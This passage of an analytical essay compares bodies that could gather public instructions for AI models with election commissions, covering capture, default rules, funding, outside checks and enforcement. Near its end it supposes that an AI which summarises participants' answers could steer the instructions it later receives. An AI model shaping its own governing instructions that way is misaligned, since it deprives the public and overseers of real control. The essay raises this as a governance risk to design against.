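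The list of options can also change the result. Suppose 52 percent of people prefer a strict instruction and 48 percent a lenient one. If the organiser lists two almost identical strict instructions and counts only first choices, each may get 26 percent, and the lenient one wins. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-copies to be common when people compare chatbot answers. They add that some standard ways of training AI models on human ratings implicitly use the Borda count, which near-copies can distort. A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), identifies conditions under which such training methods provably violate standards for combining preferences fairly.

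Participants can also try to tilt the result. If two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. The third person can pull the average down to 4 by rating it 0 instead. The median, or middle rating, removes that temptation because it stays at 6 either way.

### Who controls the existing arrangements

The best-known early exercise was Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. Anthropic and a non-profit partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). People could vote on proposed rules or add their own. According to Huang, Siddarth and colleagues in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the reason was a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how their models behave.

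The organisers merged duplicate rules and adapted the wording before using them to train a research model. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that only one of the rules was later used to train a model that Anthropic released.

Meta's Oversight Board has more power but a narrower job. It reviews decisions about what people may post on the company's platforms, such as Facebook. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised when the company published the board's charter that the board's decisions would bind even him, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). Meta pays for the board through a trust. Under the charter, the trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

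Anthropic's later consultations reached more people but gave them no more power. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and published the results the following June. Of the respondents, 48 percent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI and 64 percent feared job losses. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks "might inform" the constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have.

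| Arrangement | Who appoints the organisers | Who pays them | Who can dismiss them | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner | Anthropic and its partner | Anthropic and its partner | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees; Meta appointed the first ones | A trust that Meta funds | The trustees, for misconduct | On single posts, but not on policy |
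| Anthropic's survey and talks, 2025–26 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |

Outside the companies, Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Neither the campaign nor the forum can bind a developer. The campaign's interim secretariat is the British group Connected by Data, whose *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) covered options for involving the public, ranging from public comments on scientific reports to an independent transnational assembly chosen by lottery.

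### What reformers propose

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power a developer or government has handed to a public process:

- At level 0, the developer decides alone.
- At level 1, the public advises, but the developer chooses when to ask and what about.
- At level 2, the public process writes a complete rule, which takes effect unless the developer changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
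- At level 3, the developer cannot veto the rule, provided it is feasible.
- At level 4, a set event, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process.
- At level 5, public institutions also decide when and how these processes take place.

They put Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 for individual posts but level 1 for policy advice, and nobody designed it to represent the public. By the same test, OpenAI's 2025 exercise also looks like level 1.

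A developer could bind itself to a badly made decision, so more power is not always better on this scale. Ovadya and colleagues therefore list 13 qualities to check first, including whether participants are well informed, the process can withstand manipulation, and the developer can bind itself technically and legally. They also prefer that outside specialists run the process, partly to prevent fraud.

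One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a permanent Global AI Assembly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lottery and briefed by experts, would set goals and limits, and a separate technical body would turn these into standards.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to start faster. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

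1. AI platforms with hundreds of millions of users ask people what AI should do and must never do, and AI models draft a text from the replies within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online.
3. National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global citizens' assembly convened by the United Nations.

Some critics doubt that ordinary people can make decisions about AI. Ovadya and colleagues answer that many of these decisions depend on values rather than technical knowledge. A forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, similarly proposes that assemblies set values beforehand and judge institutions' conduct afterwards, while specialists handle technical diagnosis and emergency responses.

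### Formal separation

Legal separation helped election commissions mainly where those in power generally obeyed the law. A body that is legally separate from AI developers could likewise lack independence in practice.

This condition is partly met for AI. A court in a developer's home country could enforce a contract or trust deed that obliges the company to follow the body's decisions. That protection would be much weaker if a government controlled the AI, especially one that also controlled its courts. No AI company has the generations of trusted conduct that let Sweden's civil servants run elections without a separate commission.

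Separation also achieves little if the body has no power over the important decisions. In September 2026, Meta announced that it would test community notes, which let users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded with a public statement (Oversight Board, 2026), but the board's charter gives it no binding vote on policies like this. The board has since addressed AI companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

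A developer can also keep influence by hiring the people who check it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators cannot reassure a rival lab or government if the labs being judged hire them and set the limits they apply. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments.

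### Appointment by rivals

Rival parties can watch each other on a commission if all the main parties have seats and none has a majority. In Mexico in 1996, the main rivals were well known, and votes showed roughly how much support each had. A body collecting humanity's instructions to AI would have no comparable list of parties to seat.

If competing AI developers each nominated one board member, the nominees might not check one another, because companies that compete for customers may all want loose rules. The board would then resemble an electoral commission of established parties that agree to keep a newcomer off the ballot. Rival governments, such as those of the United States and China, could stop each other from taking over the body but might both ignore everyone else. Giving every country a vote would not solve this either, because a two-thirds majority of the UN's 193 members is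 129 countries, and the 129 smallest contain only a small minority of the world's people.

Choosing members by lottery avoids the need to identify the rivals. One Project argues that assemblies chosen this way are harder to capture because their members have no donors to please. That is plausible, but a lottery carries over any bias in the pool it draws from, as the shortage of Muslim and Yadav polling officers in Bihar showed. A global lottery among people who read English, or among users of one chatbot, would have the same problem.

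Members of an assembly also leave after a few weeks or months, while the staff stay. Ovadya and colleagues describe a hypothetical British assembly on AI in which 100 citizens deliberate for 60 hours. The members control the final recommendations, but the organising team sets the initial agenda, and the government limits what the members can change.

Appointment by rivals could therefore be most useful for choosing the staff and the expert witnesses. Developers, their critics and governments of countries without a leading AI company could each choose some of the experts, and each could have the right to see all the briefing material. Nobody would have to measure how much of humanity each group represents, though people would still disagree about which groups deserve a place.

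### Default rules

A default rule encourages compromise when both sides would rather agree than live with the default. That could be true for AI, but it is not under current arrangements. If a public consultation fails or drags on, the developer decides alone, so it loses nothing by waiting.

The default, meaning what happens if talks fail, can affect whether participants compromise. Suppose a developer values its own preferred instructions at 100 points and a compromise at 60. If it can decide alone when talks fail, it has no reason to accept the compromise. If a new model has to wait until there is an agreement, and the developer values that delay at only 20, it will accept. However, a participant who opposes the new model altogether may value the delay at 90 and refuse every compromise. A better default might let the existing model continue under its current instructions for a fixed time,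 without any new powers. The developer would then lose something from delay, and its opponents could not win a permanent ban by refusing to agree.

Ovadya and colleagues' level 2 changes the default more simply, by letting the public's rule take effect unless the developer uses the agreed procedure to stop it. The protection depends on that procedure. If the developer can veto a rule for any reason, level 2 differs little from level 1 in practice, although a public veto may still embarrass the developer.

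Under Landemore's plan, the first draft stands by default if time runs out before the later stages replace it. This is better than nothing, but the first draft would come from the AI platforms, so their owners would benefit from delaying the rest. Georgia's 2021 rules handled a similar problem by making appointments without broad support expire after six months. An expiry date on the first draft would address the problem here, provided that expiry did not return the decision to the companies. Ovadya and colleagues already allow for binding rules that last two years, or until a model passes a particular test.

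Emergencies need a separate default because an assembly cannot meet overnight. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits on emergency action in advance and that officials act quickly within them.

### Staggered terms and protected money

Under staggered terms, a government that wants to fill a commission with its allies has to wait for seats to open, and it may lose power before it finishes. AI companies do not face elections, so the same people may still run them when the last seats open. Nine-year terms also look long for a technology that changes within months.

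Staggered terms could still help if an important decision were coming soon. On a body with nine seats and nine-year terms, with one term ending each year, a company or government that gained control of appointments two years before the decision could fill only two seats. But this protects the body only if the first members were balanced, because a captured founding group would still hold seven seats when the decision came. For a single early decision, the choice of the first members matters far more than the schedule for replacing them.

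Protected budgets worked in elections because a law could require the treasury to pay even when ministers were unhappy. No global treasury exists, so the money would have to come from governments, donors or AI developers. A trust like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board prevents a company from taking back money it has given, but the company can decline to add more. A levy on all large developers, at a rate fixed several years ahead, would be closer to a protected election budget, though some government would have to collect it.

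One Project suggests that the public hold governing shares in AI companies and receive part of the wealth AI creates. That wealth could fund the body generously. But a body funded by AI companies' profits would have a reason to avoid rules that reduced those profits, so the institution that makes the rules should probably be separate from the one that holds the shares.

The body would need access to the models as well as money. A developer that paid its levy on time could still refuse to show how it trained a model or whether it had used the public's instructions. Election commissions rarely depend on the parties or candidates for basic information.

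### Outside checks

Free media, and to a lesser extent courts, made up for weak election commissions in Birch and Van Ham's study. The most useful check on a count was often a set of records that outsiders could compare with their own copies. This lesson carries over well to the body's first three tasks.

The body could publish its list of options, its rule for combining answers and the anonymous answers. Anyone could then repeat the calculation. Participants could keep a receipt that let them confirm their own answer was in the published data, as party agents keep copies of results forms. OpenAI has already released the dataset from its exercise, so researchers can test other ways of combining the rankings. The data do not show who would have taken part under fairer recruitment, or what people would have said about prompts OpenAI did not choose.

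Written answers are harder to check than rankings because someone has to summarise them. Landemore proposes that AI models do this but sees a danger in it, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that many had more extreme values than the average person. If a single model wrote the summary, the company that built it would control the only record of how the answers became a text. She argues that a discussion among several models would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. A few companies would still control all the models, however. An easy extra check would be for people with opposing views to read a random sample of the original answers and mark what the summary left out.

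The fourth task is the hardest to check from outside. A newspaper can add up polling-station results, but finding out whether a developer trained its model to follow a published instruction takes testing and access. Anthropic has begun to give such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company says it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. This is a real check, though Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

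Courts would be a weaker substitute than they were in Kenya or Malawi, because no court could annul a global consultation and order a new one. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if they accept its authority. National courts could review what a developer does in their own country, and courts in the largest markets could matter a great deal, but rulings from different countries might conflict.

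### The case that the analogy fails

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that elections are the wrong model. In an election, voters choose from a fixed list of answers and officials count the votes. The question of what AI should do for humanity has no such list, so nobody could prove a summary of the replies false the way they can with a vote count, and fraud would be hard to tell from honest interpretation.

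The body could still make part of the process countable. After the open discussion, it could put the final text to a fresh random sample of people, or to a referendum, and publish how many accepted it. OpenAI's exercise lacked this step. Acceptance would not prove that the text was the best one available, since whoever drafted it would still control what people voted on, but the vote would at least reveal whether most people rejected the summary.

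Compliance is a more serious problem. In the models of Magaloni and of Chernykh and Svolik, governments tolerate a commission because a disputed result could lead to a damaging fight. A developer or government with a very powerful AI might have little to fear from protests. If it then refused to comply, a body without soldiers could do nothing.

Landemore and Tang offer a partial answer. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 points to a lab, racing ahead is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while others race is worth nothing. The lab will slow down if

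10p > 4

where p is its estimate of the chance that the others will slow down too. A trusted body that raised this estimate from 30 to 60 percent would change the lab's decision without any power to punish it. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism resembles the one in Chernykh and Svolik's model, where a commission prevents a fight by providing information.

This works only if the labs prefer a shared slowdown. If racing while the others wait were worth 12 points, a lab would race even if it were certain that they would wait, so the body would need enforcement as well as assurance. One Project suggests controls on advanced chips, regulation and public shareholdings. Landemore expects a global text to work more like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, but ignoring it hurts a government's reputation. She concedes that many governments violate it daily.

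The AI that receives the instructions could also influence the body that collects them. AI models already help to write and apply the documents that govern them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its contributors, and OpenAI used AI models to rank answers and propose changes. Neither case shows that a model steered the result in its own favour. But an AI that interviewed the participants, summarised their answers and then received the instructions would have more influence than any ruling party has over an election commission. It could shape what people were asked, what they heard before answering and how others understood their replies.

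The election evidence supports keeping a ruling party away from the vote count. For the same reason, the model that will receive the instructions should not write the summary, and people should be able to check the work of any model that does. These safeguards help less if different companies' models share the same biases, or if future systems are so much more capable than people that nobody can check their work.

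The last objection is that an instruction to a powerful AI could be permanent. A flawed election does limited damage if voters can remove the winner a few years later, and commissions learn from their mistakes. Many of the safeguards described here, including staggered terms, reviews after each election and the gradual growth of trust, depend on elections being repeated.

The body could issue temporary instructions, start with reversible decisions, and require much wider agreement for irreversible ones. Revisiting the instructions would recreate some of the repetition that makes election safeguards work. However, an AI that accepts new instructions every few years will accept them from whoever controls the body at the time. Making instructions easy to change therefore limits the damage from an early mistake, but gives anyone who later takes over the body more to gain.
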